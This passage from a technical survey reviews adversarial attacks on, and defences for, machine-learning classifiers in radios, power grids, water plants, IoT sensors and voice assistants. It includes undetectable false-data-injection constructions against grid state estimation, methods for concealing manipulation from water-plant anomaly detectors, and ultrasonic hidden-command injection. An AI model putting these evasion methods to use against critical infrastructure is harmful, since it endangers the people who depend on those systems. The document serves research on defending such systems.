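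Sadeghi and Larsson attacked a convolutional network trained on RML2016.10a, a public dataset of 220,000 artificial signals, each with 128 I/Q pairs. The signals cover 11 modulations and signal-to-noise ratios from −20 to 18 dB. For each signal, they computed the gradient towards every wrong label, found the smallest change in each direction that caused an error, and kept the smallest of these. When the change had the same power as the noise (a perturbation-to-noise ratio of 0 dB), the network misclassified every signal.

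This attacker knows the network, the exact signal and its timing. Sadeghi and Larsson then dropped these assumptions. They collected gradient directions from a sample of signals and used the direction these had most in common as a universal perturbation, a single pattern meant to work on any signal. With a tenth of the signal's power, it halved the network's accuracy, while random noise of the same power reduced accuracy far less. A pattern computed on a substitute network and shifted by a random amount worked nearly as well. In all these tests, however, they added the perturbation directly to the recorded samples.

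### What the air does to a perturbation

A perturbation transmitted over the air weakens, reflects off walls and reaches the receiver with a different phase. Suppose a classifier would mislabel a signal if one of its in-phase (I) values fell by 0.2, and the attacker transmits that change. If the path shifts the phase by a quarter of a cycle, the change appears in the quadrature (Q) value instead. If it shifts the phase by half a cycle, the I value rises by 0.2, which may make the classifier more certain of the right label.

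In *Channel-Aware Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Wireless Signal Classifiers*, Kim, Sagduyu and colleagues (2020) measured this loss in a simulation with the same dataset and network. At low PNRs, an attack that ignored the channel (the path from attacker to receiver) barely reduced accuracy. An attacker who knew the channel could compensate for it and lower accuracy considerably. The best method corrected the phase and put most of the power where the channel was strong. Dividing the perturbation by the channel also corrected the phase, but it put most of the power where the channel was weak and did worse.

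An attacker gained more from knowing the channel than from knowing the signal. A perturbation designed for one receiver had no effect on a second receiver with a different channel, although an attacker who knew both channels could fool both receivers at once. At high perturbation-to-noise ratios, an attacker who knew only the channel's statistics and used a substitute network of a different design did about as well as one who ignored the channel. The need to know the channel may protect receivers that only listen, because an attacker would normally measure the channel from the target's transmissions.

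Kim and colleagues assumed that the perturbation arrives synchronized with the signal. Flowers, Buehrer and Headley (2019), in *Evaluating Adversarial Evasion Attacks in the Context of Wireless Communications*, point out that this holds only if the transmitter adds the perturbation to its own signal. A separate device can't rely on this timing, so it needs a perturbation that works at any time offset.

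Flowers and colleagues simulated a transmitter that adds a perturbation to its own signal to fool a classifier. For one BPSK signal, random noise with half the perturbation's power was enough on average to restore the correct label, though this did not happen with every signal they examined. The perturbation also makes the message harder for the intended receiver to read. To keep the error rate at its previous level, a BPSK transmitter needed about 2 dB more power, or nearly 60% more. To push the classifier's accuracy below 20%, a QPSK transmitter needed 4 dB more, or two and a half times the power, which few battery-powered sensors could supply.

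Despite these obstacles, Sandler, Relich and colleagues (2022) demonstrated the attack between real radios in *Real-time Over-the-air Adversarial Perturbations for Digital Communications using Deep Neural Networks*. They used one pattern for each type of modulation, so the attacker did not need to know the message or match its timing. They also showed that a separate device could transmit the pattern.

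### Passing robustness from a large model to a small one

A receiver with little memory needs a small model, and adversarial training suits small models less well. Zhang and colleagues found this with two transformers. A transformer cuts a window of samples into patches and calculates how much weight to give every other patch when it interprets each one. The table of these weights is called an attention map:

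A = softmax( QKᵀ / √d )

Q and K are matrices that the network computes from the patches (this Q is unrelated to the quadrature component), d is the length of each row of K, and softmax turns each row of the result into weights that add up to 1.

The large transformer had four layers and 801,675 parameters, and the compact one had two layers and 230,699 parameters. After adversarial training, the large model correctly classified 63.1% of signals under a PGD attack at a PNR of −10 dB, compared with 50.8% for the compact model. At −30 dB, where the perturbation is tiny, the large model classified 86.3% correctly and the compact model 78.8%.

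Knowledge distillation trains a small "student" model to imitate a large "teacher", usually by copying its output probabilities. If the teacher rates a signal as 70% likely to be QPSK and 25% likely to be 8PSK (which uses eight phases), the student learns how similar the two look, which it could not learn from the label "QPSK" alone. Earlier work on robust distillation used this method with an adversarially trained teacher.

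Zhang and colleagues' method, called ATARD, passes on attention maps instead. They first train the teacher adversarially. For every batch of the student's training data, they compute adversarial examples x′ with three steps of PGD, feed them to both models, and adjust the student to reduce

L = J(f(x′), y) + Σₖ₌₁…₃ ‖Tₖ − S₁‖ + Σₖ₌₂…₄ ‖Tₖ − S₂‖

The first term is the student's ordinary loss on the adversarial examples. Tₖ is the attention map of the teacher's layer k, and S₁ and S₂ are the maps of the student's two layers. The student's first layer learns from the teacher's first three layers, and its second layer from the last three. The student learns the right answer and also which parts of a disturbed signal the robust teacher relies on. The receiver needs only the trained student, so the defence adds no computation when the model runs.

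The tests used 1,000 signals from RML2016.10a with an SNR of 10 dB, and the results are averages over ten runs. FGM resembles FGSM but uses the gradient itself rather than only its signs. The table shows the compact model's accuracy at a PNR of −10 dB, calculated from the differences that Zhang and colleagues report and then rounded.

| Training of the compact model | Accuracy under FGM | Accuracy under PGD |
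|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | about 55% | about 37% |
| Adversarial training | about 58% | 50.8% |
| Best earlier distillation method | about 65% | about 53% |
| ATARD | 71.7% | about 63% |

With ATARD, the student did as well against PGD as the adversarially trained large model, with less than a third of the parameters. On a second dataset, which includes fading channels and sudden bursts of noise, ATARD beat adversarial training by 19 points with one type of fading and almost 10 with another, when the perturbation had a hundredth of the power of the bursts. But Zhang and colleagues passed only the signals through these simulated channels and added the perturbation afterwards, at the receiver, so they tested the attacker's best case.

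The evaluation of ATARD did not include an attack tailored to it. This matters less than it would for many defences, because ATARD changes only the model's parameters and adds no separate component in front of the model that an attacker would have to bypass. PGD with full access to the trained student model is therefore close to what an informed attacker would do.

The PGD attack in their test may have been too weak. Its step length depends on the size of the gradient, and the ATARD model's average gradient is less than a quarter as large as a normally trained model's (0.015 against 0.066). After the first step, the same settings therefore move the signal less when the target is ATARD. Zhang and colleagues take the small gradient as a sign that the model is less sensitive to perturbations, but a gradient can also be small because something in the model hides it, as the rounding in the storeroom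 did. Attacks transferred from other models are a partial check because they do not use the target's gradient. PGD examples computed on a smaller transformer left ATARD with 80.0% accuracy, so they did less harm than the direct attack. This is evidence against a hidden gradient, but a longer attack with rescaled steps would be a better test.

The perturbations on RML2016.10a also went no higher than −10 dB. Sadeghi and Larsson's limit for an imperceptible perturbation is 0 dB, which allows ten times as much power.

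The student model may be too large for a low-power receiver. At four bytes per parameter, it takes up about 900 KiB, nearly all the program storage of the largest class 3 device. A developer can shrink it by quantising it, which means storing each parameter in fewer bits. Zhang and colleagues ran their experiments on a desktop graphics card and did not measure speed or energy use on a low-power device.

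Shortening the window might also save energy. Flowers and colleagues trained the same network on windows of 128, 256 and 512 samples. Without an attack, the longest window gave the best accuracy. Once the perturbation had more than about 3% of the signal's energy, the order reversed and the shortest window did best, because a longer window also gives the attacker more numbers to change.

### Other defences for radio classifiers

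Zhang and colleagues compared ATARD only with adversarial training and other distillation methods, not with defences designed for radio. Five of the six researchers also developed a radio defence, presented in *Countermeasures Against Adversarial Examples in Radio Signal Classification* (2024), which first appeared in a journal in 2021. It uses neural rejection, which lets the classifier refuse to label a suspicious signal. The researchers also added random noise to the training data and slightly softened the labels, and they report better results than with rejection alone. Kokalj-Filipovic, Miller and colleagues had proposed an earlier defence in *Mitigation of Adversarial Examples in RF Deep Classifiers Utilizing AutoEncoder Pre-training* (2019), which first trains part of the network to reconstruct signals, although the *Countermeasures* researchers describe theirs as the first for modulation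 classifiers.

Kim and colleagues tried randomised smoothing. Adding a little noise to the training signals improved accuracy at every PNR they tested, probably because the network had too few training examples for its size. At run time, the receiver classifies 20 noisy copies of each signal and gives no answer if the majority could too easily have arisen by chance. In one example, 14 copies of a disturbed QAM64 signal got the correct label and six were labelled QAM16, so the receiver gave no answer. In another, all 20 copies got the correct label. Classifying each signal 20 times uses a lot of energy for a receiver with a small battery.

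Replacing the neural network with a simpler classifier does not prevent adversarial attacks. In *Adversarial Machine Learning Attack on Modulation Classification* (2019), adversarial examples computed on a neural network also misled conventional machine learning classifiers.

Adversarial training protects best against the attacks used in training. *Adapt under Attack and Domain Shift* (2025) therefore trains on a range of attacks, with the aim of resisting unfamiliar ones. It also adapts the classifier to new channels, because the conditions at a receiver often differ from those in the training data.

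### Cleaning the signal first

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A JiT-Based Denoising Defense Method Against Adversarial Examples*, leave the classifier alone and clean its input. They train a separate transformer on mixtures of a clean signal x and random noise n,

xₜ = t · x + (1 − t) · n

and teach it to recover x. A value of t = 1 stands for a clean signal and t = 0 for pure noise. In use, the receiver passes every signal through this denoiser once, with t set to a fixed value, and classifies the result. A lower value removes more of the perturbation but also more of the signal.

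Liu and colleagues tested this on signals at an SNR of 10 dB from RML2018.01A, a dataset with 24 modulations. The table shows the classifier's accuracy for four values of t. AutoAttack is a combination of four attacks. The number after PGD and AutoAttack is the largest change to any I or Q value.

| t | No attack | PGD, 0.1 | PGD, 0.2 | AutoAttack, 0.1 | Carlini-Wagner, 9 iterations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
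| 0.70 | 37.69% | 38.97% | 36.70% | 32.33% | 36.33% |
| 0.80 | 53.50% | 44.97% | 38.63% | 41.00% | 46.67% |
| 0.85 | 70.00% | 42.30% | 37.10% | 46.73% | 61.25% |
| 0.90 | 80.39% | 37.89% | 34.07% | 49.30% | 70.67% |

They chose 0.85 as a compromise. At this setting, the denoiser's accuracy under PGD was at least 20.58% higher in relative terms than that of adversarial training, a difference of at least six points. Without an attack, the denoiser reached 70% and adversarial training about 64%, but a value of 0.90 would have given the denoiser 80%. Under the Carlini-Wagner attack, adversarial training reached only 32.12%. Training the denoiser took 1.21 hours on a graphics card, and adversarial training took 14.68 hours.

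The comparison probably overstates how well the denoiser works. Liu and colleagues describe no attack that takes it into account, and their results suggest that they did not try one. At t = 0.70, accuracy under the weaker PGD attack in the table was slightly higher than without any attack (38.97% against 37.69%). An attacker targeting the whole system would not choose a change that raises accuracy, since leaving the signal alone would do more harm. The denoiser did well against Carlini-Wagner for a similar reason. Almost any processing can undo that attack's minimal changes, which also rarely transferred between activity recognisers.

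An adaptive attack would be easy to build. The denoiser is an ordinary neural network that runs once, so an attacker can treat it and the classifier as a single model and run PGD through both. ATARD was tested against the equivalent attack, PGD on the complete defended model, but the two studies' accuracies are not comparable because their datasets and perturbation budgets differ.

The denoiser is also far too large for most of the devices ATARD is meant for. It has six layers of width 256, and in a standard design attention alone would need about 1.6 million parameters, almost seven times as many as the whole ATARD student. The receiver would have to run both the denoiser and the classifier on every signal.

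## Readings from industrial sensors and power meters

The readings from a power grid or a water plant constrain one another, whereas a radio receiver has to accept almost any signal. If a pump is running and the valve behind it is open, the flow meter should show a flow and the tank downstream should fill. Grid engineers have used such relations to find faulty readings since about 1970. Their method and learned detectors share a weakness.

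### The residual test

A control centre cannot measure everything it needs to know about a grid. It collects readings from meters on power lines and in substations and uses them to calculate state variables, such as the voltage angle at each junction. Engineers call this state estimation. They often simplify the equations, because the full ones take a lot of computation and sometimes yield no solution. In the simplified model, the readings depend linearly on the state variables:

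z = Hx + e

Here z contains the m meter readings, x the n state variables and e the measurement errors. The matrix H has one row per meter and one column per state variable, and its values follow from the grid's layout and the electrical properties of the lines. There are normally more meters than state variables, so the readings are partly redundant.

The control centre computes x̂, the estimate that best fits the meter readings z, and uses it to calculate Hx̂, the values the meters should have shown. The residual ‖z − Hx̂‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between the actual readings and these values. If the residual exceeds a threshold τ, the software reports bad data.

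Suppose three equally accurate meters measure the same quantity, and their errors have a standard deviation of 1. H is then a column of three ones, and x̂ is the average reading. A threshold of 2.45 gives a false-alarm rate of 5%. If all three meters show 100 and an attacker adds 5 to one reading, the estimate rises by 1.67. The readings now differ from the estimate by 3.33, −1.67 and −1.67, so the residual is 4.08 and the software raises an alarm. If the attacker adds 5 to all three readings, the estimate rises by 5 and the residual stays at zero.

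Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, proved that the same thing can happen in any grid described by the linear model. The attacker picks an error c for the state variables and adds a = Hc to the readings. The best estimate then becomes x̂ + c, and the new residual is

‖z + Hc − H(x̂ + c)‖ = ‖z − Hx̂‖

The two Hc terms cancel, so the residual does not change, however large c is. The false readings are consistent with a different state of the grid in which every equation still holds. Lowering the threshold would produce more false alarms without making this attack any easier to detect.

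An attacker who controls two of the three meters and adds 5 to both will fail the test, but may still corrupt the estimate. The change raises the estimate by 3.33 and again gives a residual of 4.08. A traditional response to such an alarm is to remove the reading that differs most from the estimate and start again. Here that removes the correct reading, which differs by 3.33, and keeps the two false ones, which differ by only 1.67. The remaining readings agree, and the estimate is wrong by 5. Engineers knew that several bad readings could interact in this way and developed better methods of finding them. But these methods start with the same residual test, so an attack of the form a = Hc never triggers them.

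The attacker can also exploit the errors that the test tolerates. An attacker who controls one meter can add almost 3 to its reading before the residual reaches 2.45, which moves the estimate by almost 1. Liu and colleagues call this a generalised false data injection attack.

### How many meters the attacker needs

In the example above, an undetectable attack requires all three meters. In general, Liu and colleagues proved that an attacker who controls more than m − n meters can always find an undetectable attack. A defender who protects fewer than n meters therefore always leaves enough meters unprotected for such an attack. Protecting n meters is enough if their readings alone determine every state variable, because the attacker cannot change those readings and only c = 0 leaves them all unchanged. In the example, protecting one meter would be enough.

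Most attackers need far fewer than m − n meters because each state variable affects only nearby meters, which leaves most entries in H at zero. Liu and colleagues simulated a standard test grid with 300 junctions and 1,122 meters. In most cases, falsifying 10 meters was enough to introduce any error the attacker chose into one state variable.

Real attackers would find this harder. They have to know H, which normally only the control centre knows and which changes whenever a line goes out of service. Many of the meters are in guarded substations, and experienced operators may also notice that something is wrong. The linear model is only an approximation, less accurate for large grids, so a change that fits it perfectly may not fit the full equations.

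Attackers may be able to build a model of how a plant behaves by observing it. *Design and Detection of Covert Man-in-the-Middle Cyberattacks on Water Treatment Plants* (2025) simulates such attackers and compares two detectors. CUSUM, the traditional one, adds up deviations over time and raises an alarm when the total gets too large. PASAD compares a signal's recent course with patterns from normal operation. PASAD worked better with noisy sensors and inaccurate models, while CUSUM depended more on careful tuning and often did worse against gradual attacks.

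### Detectors that learn how a plant behaves

Most plants have no written model like H to describe how their sensor readings relate. Their pumps switch on and off, tanks fill over hours and chemicals react. A learned detector can derive the relations between sensors, including nonlinear and delayed ones, from recordings of normal operation. It doesn't need recordings of attacks, which are hard to collect without damaging the plant.

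Erba, Taormina and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems*, studied a detector built on an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to reproduce its own input. Because the network has seen only normal readings, it reproduces those well and unusual ones badly. For N sensors with readings rᵢ and reconstructions vᵢ, the detector calculates

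error = (1/N) Σ (rᵢ − vᵢ)²

and averages this over recent time steps. It raises an alarm if the average exceeds a threshold that 99.5% of the training data stayed below. This is the residual test with a neural network in place of H, and an attacker can beat it in the same way, by sending readings that the network reproduces well.

Erba and colleagues studied attackers who have already manipulated a plant and falsify the readings on their way to the detector to hide the effects. The study's two datasets are BATADAL, which comes from a simulated water network with 43 readings every 15 minutes, and WADI, which comes from a real water distribution testbed in Singapore with 82 readings every second. Before any concealment, the detector's recall (the share of time steps under attack that it caught) was 0.60 on BATADAL and 0.68 on WADI.

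Attackers can hide from the detector in three ways. They can replay readings recorded at the same hour on an earlier day. If they know the detector, they can search for values it is less likely to flag, starting with the sensor that has the largest error. If they don't, they can train an autoencoder on normal readings and pass the suspicious readings through it to make them look more normal. The table shows the detector's recall after each kind of concealment, for attackers who control every sensor or only those connected to one of the plant's controllers.

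| Data and access | Replay | Search with full knowledge | Attacker's own autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| BATADAL, all sensors | 0 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| WADI, all sensors | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.31 |
| BATADAL, one controller | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| WADI, one controller | 0.64 | 0.12 | 0.36 |

An attacker who controls every sensor does not need machine learning, because replaying old readings works at least as well and requires no computation.

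### Attackers who reach only some of the sensors

Large plants have several controllers, sometimes kilometres apart, so an attacker may well reach only one. Replay then creates contradictions, such as yesterday's tank level next to today's pump flow. In one BATADAL test, replay made attacks easier to detect than no concealment did, unless the attacker controlled at least 40 of the 43 sensors. Erba and colleagues' other results don't support their general conclusion that replay is counterproductive for anyone with less than 95% of the sensors. Replaying the sensors of a single BATADAL controller lowered the detector's recall from 0.60 to 0.36, and on WADI replay began to help the attacker at about three sensors.

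The search with full knowledge needed to change very few sensors. On WADI, changing 4 of the 82 readings lowered recall from 0.68 to 0.12. This may be because the error averages squared differences, so a few badly reconstructed sensors can account for most of the total, and an attacker who can rewrite their readings can remove most of the error.

An attacker without knowledge of the detector needed little data. With 16 hours of normal recordings from WADI and control of every sensor, the attacker's autoencoder lowered the detector's recall to 0.24. With all 14 days of recordings, it lowered recall only to 0.31. More data should not make the attack less effective, so differences of this size may be due to chance in training.

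Erba and colleagues also ran the detector live on the WADI testbed and manipulated the plant five times. The detector caught four of the manipulations when they were not concealed, and none when either of the two computed forms of concealment was used. The attackers could alter every sensor, so the trial confirms that the concealment can be computed fast enough, but not that an attacker who can alter only some of them would succeed in practice. The detector also raised two false alarms in seven hours of normal operation, a rate of about seven a day.

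The researchers argue that adversarial training doesn't apply to such detectors because the defender has no attack examples to train on. This is true of a detector trained only on normal data, but an operator with a good simulator could generate attacks, conceal them with these same methods and train a second model on the results. Authenticating every sensor's messages would stop anyone from altering them in transit, but many plants contain decades-old equipment that cannot do this. Authentication also wouldn't protect against an intruder on the computer that runs the detector.

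An operator who can protect only a few sensors would probably start with the most important ones. Xaviar and Ardakanian (2025), in *Budgeted Indirect Adversarial Attack on Graph-Based Anomaly Detection in Sensor Networks*, tested whether this is enough to protect detectors that use graph neural networks. These detectors predict each sensor's next reading from the recent readings of related sensors, and raise an alarm when the actual reading is too far from the prediction.

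Suppose a tank's level should be 5 metres but has risen to 9. The protected level sensor correctly reports 9, the detector predicts 5 from the flow meters and other nearby sensors, and the difference of 4 sets off the alarm. If an attacker alters the flow readings until the detector predicts 8, the difference is only 1 and the alarm does not go off, even though the level sensor is untouched. The attacker can also cause a false alarm the same way when the level is normal.

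The BETA attack identifies the few neighbours with the most influence on the prediction, then runs PGD on their readings alone. The attacker knows which sensors the detector treats as related but not the detector's parameters. On three real datasets, BETA lowered the F1 scores of two detectors by 36% to 50% on average. Xaviar and Ardakanian conclude that protecting a sensor is "entirely ineffective" if its neighbours are unprotected. This is too strong, since the detectors still kept about 50% to 64% of their score on average. However, protecting a sensor in a graph network does not guarantee a limit on what the attacker can do, as protecting a meter does in the linear grid model.

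### Transferred attacks on charging and clean-room data

Other anomaly detectors learn from examples of both normal and anomalous records, as the traffic classifiers did. In *Analysis of Transferable Adversarial Evasion Attack Detection in IoT and Industrial ADS*, Meskini, Alcaraz and colleagues (2025) trained six such detectors on two datasets. Four were tree ensembles (CatBoost, LightGBM, XGBoost and a random forest) and two were neural networks.

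The first dataset uses six features, including energy, fee and duration, to describe sessions at charging stations for electric vehicles. All the original records were normal, so earlier researchers randomly altered 20% of them and labelled those as anomalies. The second dataset comes from a testbed that imitates a clean room for making computer chips. It has 11 features, such as temperature, humidity and gas levels, and its anomalies occurred while the sensors were running.

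The attackers had the data but did not know the detectors. They trained a substitute neural network, computed adversarial examples on it with four methods, and sent these to all six detectors. The methods were PGD and three related ones that image researchers had designed to transfer well between models. MIFGSM keeps some of the direction of its earlier steps, TIM optimises the change over shifted copies of the input, and DIM randomly varies the input. The attackers could change only continuous features and had to keep each one within its valid range.

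The table gives the detection rate (the share of anomalies detected) under MIFGSM for three values of the perturbation budget ε.

| Detector | Charging, no attack | Charging, ε = 0.11 | Charging, ε = 0.91 | Clean room, no attack | Clean room, ε = 0.11 | Clean room, ε = 0.91 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CatBoost | 0.921 | 0.835 | 0.508 | 0.978 | 0.940 | 0.754 |
| LightGBM | 0.892 | 0.812 | 0.493 | 0.963 | 0.896 | 0.679 |
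| Random forest | 0.910 | 0.828 | 0.492 | 0.955 | 0.903 | 0.664 |
| XGBoost | 0.908 | 0.829 | 0.506 | 0.970 | 0.881 | 0.687 |
| Multilayer perceptron | 0.927 | 0.886 | 0.597 | 0.582 | 0.567 | 0.493 |
| Deep neural network | 0.725 | 0.680 | 0.499 | 0.478 | 0.478 | 0.478 |

On the charging data, PGD and TIM did about as much damage as MIFGSM. DIM did much less, and left CatBoost with a detection rate of 0.798 even at the largest budget.

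On the clean-room data, the tree ensembles lost between 22 and 29 points at the largest budget, while the perceptron lost 9 and the deep network lost none. The neural networks missed about half of the anomalies even before any attack, so their scores had less room to fall, though Meskini and colleagues take the difference as a sign that trees are more sensitive to perturbations. Under the strongest version of each of the four attacks, every tree ensemble still detected more anomalies than either neural network did without an attack, so the trees remain the better choice for an operator.

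The results for large budgets are also hard to interpret. If the features run from 0 to 1, as is common, a budget of 0.91 lets the attacker replace almost any value with almost any other. The attacker could make a dangerously high temperature look normal, and no detector could then recognise the anomaly from that sensor. Meskini and colleagues regard budgets above 0.3 as too conspicuous for a stealthy attack, and included them to see how the defences would perform.

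Their separate table of attack success rates makes the attacks look far weaker than they were. The paper's formula defines the success rate as the share of anomalies that the detector misses, so the rate for CatBoost on the charging data at ε = 0.11 should be about 16.5%, but the table gives 2.38%. The tree ensembles' figures would fit if the researchers had divided the missed anomalies by all records, including normal ones, and if anomalies made up between 15% and 16% of those records.

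As with A2PM's traffic records, each feature stayed within its range, but the features could be inconsistent with one another. The energy delivered in a charging session should roughly equal the average power multiplied by the charging time, and the fee should match the tariff. The attacks did not have to preserve either relation, so a simple check of the kind used in power grids might detect many of the altered records.

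### Feature squeezing

An operator can leave the anomaly detector as it is and put a second detector in front of it to look for adversarial inputs. Feature squeezing does this without any training. It removes fine detail from the input, for example by rounding, and compares the model's outputs for the original and simplified versions. An adversarial example often depends on small, precise changes, so simplifying it should change the output. The output for an input that hasn't been tampered with should stay much the same.

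Meskini and colleagues measured the difference between the two answers with the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

D = Σ P · ln(P / Q)

where P contains the model's probabilities for the original input and Q those for the simplified one. They flagged any input with D above 0.1. If a model considers a record 60% likely to be normal before rounding and 30% likely afterwards, D is 0.19 and the record looks adversarial. If the second figure is 50%, D is only 0.02.

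They tried several ways to simplify the data. Bit-depth reduction rounds each feature to one of 16 evenly spaced levels. Smoothing replaces each value with the mean or median of itself and its neighbours in time. Binning sorts values into intervals that have either equal widths or equal numbers of records.

None of these methods worked for every model. Bit-depth reduction reached an F1 score of 0.79 for XGBoost on the clean-room data, but only 0.14 for the random forest on the same data and 0.14 for XGBoost on the charging data. Equal-width binning scored at least 0.70 for the perceptron on the clean-room data, but at most 0.28 for any model on the charging data. An operator would have to test every combination of model and method on adversarial examples to find one that works.

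The main problem seems to be that simplifying the data also changes how the model classifies unaltered records. When the detectors classified the rounded or smoothed records directly, F1 scores on the charging data mostly fell to between 0.2 and 0.35. Bit-depth reduction lowered CatBoost's score under MIFGSM from 0.77 to 0.28. If 15% to 16% of the records are anomalies, a model that labels everything anomalous would score about 0.27, and many of the results are close to that. Coarse rounding does little harm to photographs because neighbouring pixels carry much of the same information, but a charging record has only six numbers, and a tree may split on a difference smaller than the gap between two rounding levels. Smoothing suits charging records even less, because the next row may belong to another customer.

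### Training on weak attacks

Detectors trained only on unaltered data also did badly. An isolation forest scored between 0.33 and 0.42. A generative adversarial network, which Meskini and colleagues used much like an autoencoder to reconstruct its input, scored at most 0.36. MANDA, a method from network security, looks for records where the model's prediction differs from those for similar training data or changes easily under small perturbations. It scored between 0.00 and 0.57, depending on the model.

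A CatBoost classifier trained on both unaltered and adversarial records did far better, with F1 scores of 0.93 to 0.95 on the charging data and 0.99 on the clean-room data. The researchers trained it only on weak perturbations, with budgets between 0.003 and 0.3, but it also recognised much stronger ones. One version trained on MIFGSM and TIM and another trained on PGD and TIM each did equally well on the attacks it had not seen. A similarly trained neural network scored 0.85 to 0.92 on the charging data but only 0.62 to 0.66 on the clean-room data.

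It is unclear how well this would carry over to a truly new attack. All four methods follow the gradient of a substitute network, and their results can be almost identical. For CatBoost on the clean-room data, MIFGSM, PGD and TIM produced the same detection rate to three decimal places at every budget, so a classifier trained on one of these attacks has in effect been trained on the others. Meskini and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test attacks that work without gradients. They also did not test an adaptive attack, in which the attacker would look for a change that fools both the anomaly detector and the CatBoost classifier.

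The trained classifiers need little computation to run. The researchers report execution times below 0.0001 seconds, processor use of around 2.5% to 3% and energy consumption below 0.00004 kilowatt-hours, although the neural network had occasional peaks in time and energy under TIM. The time and energy limits can hardly refer to the same calculation, because 0.00004 kilowatt-hours is 144 joules, and a processor that used that much in 0.0001 seconds would draw more than a megawatt. The energy figure probably covers a longer run, so it is of little use for estimating battery life.

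### Switching between two models

A detector of adversarial inputs is more useful if the system can still give an answer after an alarm. Gungor, Rosing and Aksanli (2023), in *DODEM*, keep two versions of the same prediction model, one trained normally and one adversarially retrained. Adversarial retraining made their models more accurate under attack and less accurate otherwise, so the system uses the retrained version only for inputs that look adversarial. (SAGE, which has an author in common with DODEM, later applied a similar idea to traffic records with ten defences.)

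The models predict how long a machine will run before it fails, so its owner can plan maintenance. An attacker who makes a worn part look healthy may cause a breakdown. Gungor and colleagues used C-MAPSS, a NASA dataset of simulated aircraft engines with 21 sensors each. The dataset has four parts of differing complexity.

The system computes 37 features from each window of readings to decide whether the input looks adversarial. Eight are simple statistics such as the mean and range, four measure how irregular the signal is, and 25 come from an autoencoder. A novelty detector trained only on unaltered data then checks whether the window is unusual. Local outlier factor, the better of the two detectors tested, compares the density of data points around the new point with the density around its neighbours. Its average F2 score was 89%. F2 is similar to F1 but gives more weight to catching every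 attack.

The F2 score was lower when attacks were rare. On one part of the data, it was 78% when 1% of the inputs were adversarial and 98% when 20% were. Gungor and colleagues infer that rare attacks are harder to recognise, but the score would fall even if they were not. A detector that catches every attack and wrongly flags 1% of normal inputs has an F2 score of 83% when 1% of inputs are adversarial, because about half of its alarms are false, and 99% when 20% are. The researchers also report the best result over several detector settings, but an operator could not choose the best setting without knowing the attacks in advance.

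For the retraining, they computed adversarial examples on a substitute network trained on a different part of the data, and added enough to equal 1% of the training set. They then attacked between 1% and 20% of the test inputs with FGSM and two iterative methods. The table shows how much lower DODEM's average prediction error was than each individual model's. Each range covers the four parts of the dataset.

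| Attack | Compared with the normal model | Compared with the retrained model |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 27% to 43% | 18% to 36% |
| Basic iterative method | 33% to 45% | 21% to 37% |
| Momentum iterative method | 21% to 49% | 15% to 35% |

In the best single case, the error was 64.6% lower than the normal model's. The gain over the retrained model is plausible because that model handles unaltered inputs badly, and most of the test inputs were unaltered.

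Gungor and colleagues describe the attacks as white-box, but the attacker in their test knows only the prediction model and ignores the novelty detector. An attacker who also knew about the detector would choose a change that keeps the 37 features ordinary, so that the system passes the input to the unprotected normal model. Or they could make legitimate inputs look unusual, so that the system uses the less accurate model. The detector also has to distinguish attacks from real faults, which are unusual too. Since the engines are simulated, the study can't show how often an unfamiliar fault in a real machine would trigger the detector.

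### Physical rules against poisoned training data

Learned detectors also depend on their training data. *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (2026) contaminated the training data of eleven detectors for SWaT, a water treatment testbed. Adding noise to the features had little effect at the strength tested, but injecting extra samples harmed the detectors more.

When several plants train a shared detector by federated learning, a dishonest plant can inject such samples without sending a suspicious update. *Physics-Attested Federated Learning* (2026) therefore checks each plant's data against physical rules before the plant may contribute. For example, a rule might require that the water level in a tank rises only if more water flows in than out. The study used nine rules on SWaT, and 0.36% of honest records violated them. The rules covered 20 of 35 recorded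 attacks, where an attack counts as covered if more than 1% of its records violate a rule.

An adaptive attacker can adjust the poisoned data until they satisfy all the rules, much as Liu's attacker adds only errors that fit H. These adjustments distorted the poison and made it less effective, but the shared model still learned to accept the attack. The defence removed 19% to 40% of the damage in runs where the check excluded none of the three attackers, 75% to 86% where it excluded one, and 100% where it excluded all three.

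Coverage depended heavily on the choice of rules. The full set of nine covered attacks that made up 82% of all attack records, compared with about 10% for only five of the nine rules. The share of honest records that broke a rule was only slightly lower with five rules, at 0.21%. Each additional rule also gives an adaptive attacker another equation to satisfy, ideally one that involves a sensor they can't reach.

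## Sound and voice-controlled devices in the home

A smart speaker cannot check whether a command to open the garage door is false by testing it against the laws of physics, as a water plant can with its sensor readings. *Light Commands* (Sugawara, Genkin and colleagues, 2020) observes that makers of voice-controlled devices have in effect relied on walls and locked doors for security. The devices treat anyone close enough to speak to them as a legitimate user.

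### From the microphone to the command

Most phones and smart speakers use MEMS microphones, which manufacturers etch into silicon much like computer chips. Sound bends a thin membrane next to a fixed plate, and a small circuit turns the movement into a voltage. An amplifier strengthens this signal, and a low-pass filter removes frequencies above about 20 kHz (20,000 vibrations per second), the upper limit of human hearing. A converter then measures the filtered signal, typically 44,100 times a second.

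Software on the device waits for a wake word such as "Alexa" or "Hey Siri". Some assistants then check whether the voice is the owner's, while others accept any voice. The device usually sends the recording to a server, where a machine-learned speech recogniser turns it into text. Another program matches the text to an action and sends the command to a lock, a lamp or a thermostat.

Voice-controlled devices can accept false commands in two ways. The microphone may pick up a signal that people don't hear, which the recogniser then correctly transcribes as a command. Or the recogniser may misinterpret a sound that everyone can hear. Adversarial training might make misinterpretations rarer, but it would not stop hidden commands, because the recogniser already transcribes them correctly.

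### Commands in ultrasound

An ideal microphone's output doubles when its input doubles, but real hardware deviates slightly from this. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *DolphinAttack*, describe the deviation with a squared term:

output = A · s + B · s²

Here s is the incoming sound, and A and B depend on the hardware. The attacker plays an ultrasonic tone of frequency f and varies its strength in step with the spoken command m, so that s = (1 + m) · cos(2πft). Squaring this gives

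s² = (½ + m + ½m²) · (1 + cos(4πft))

The low-pass filter removes everything near f and 2f, leaving B · (½ + m + ½m²) from the squared term. This contains the command m at ordinary speech frequencies, although no such sound was in the room. The filter can't remove m because the microphone produces it before the signal reaches the filter.

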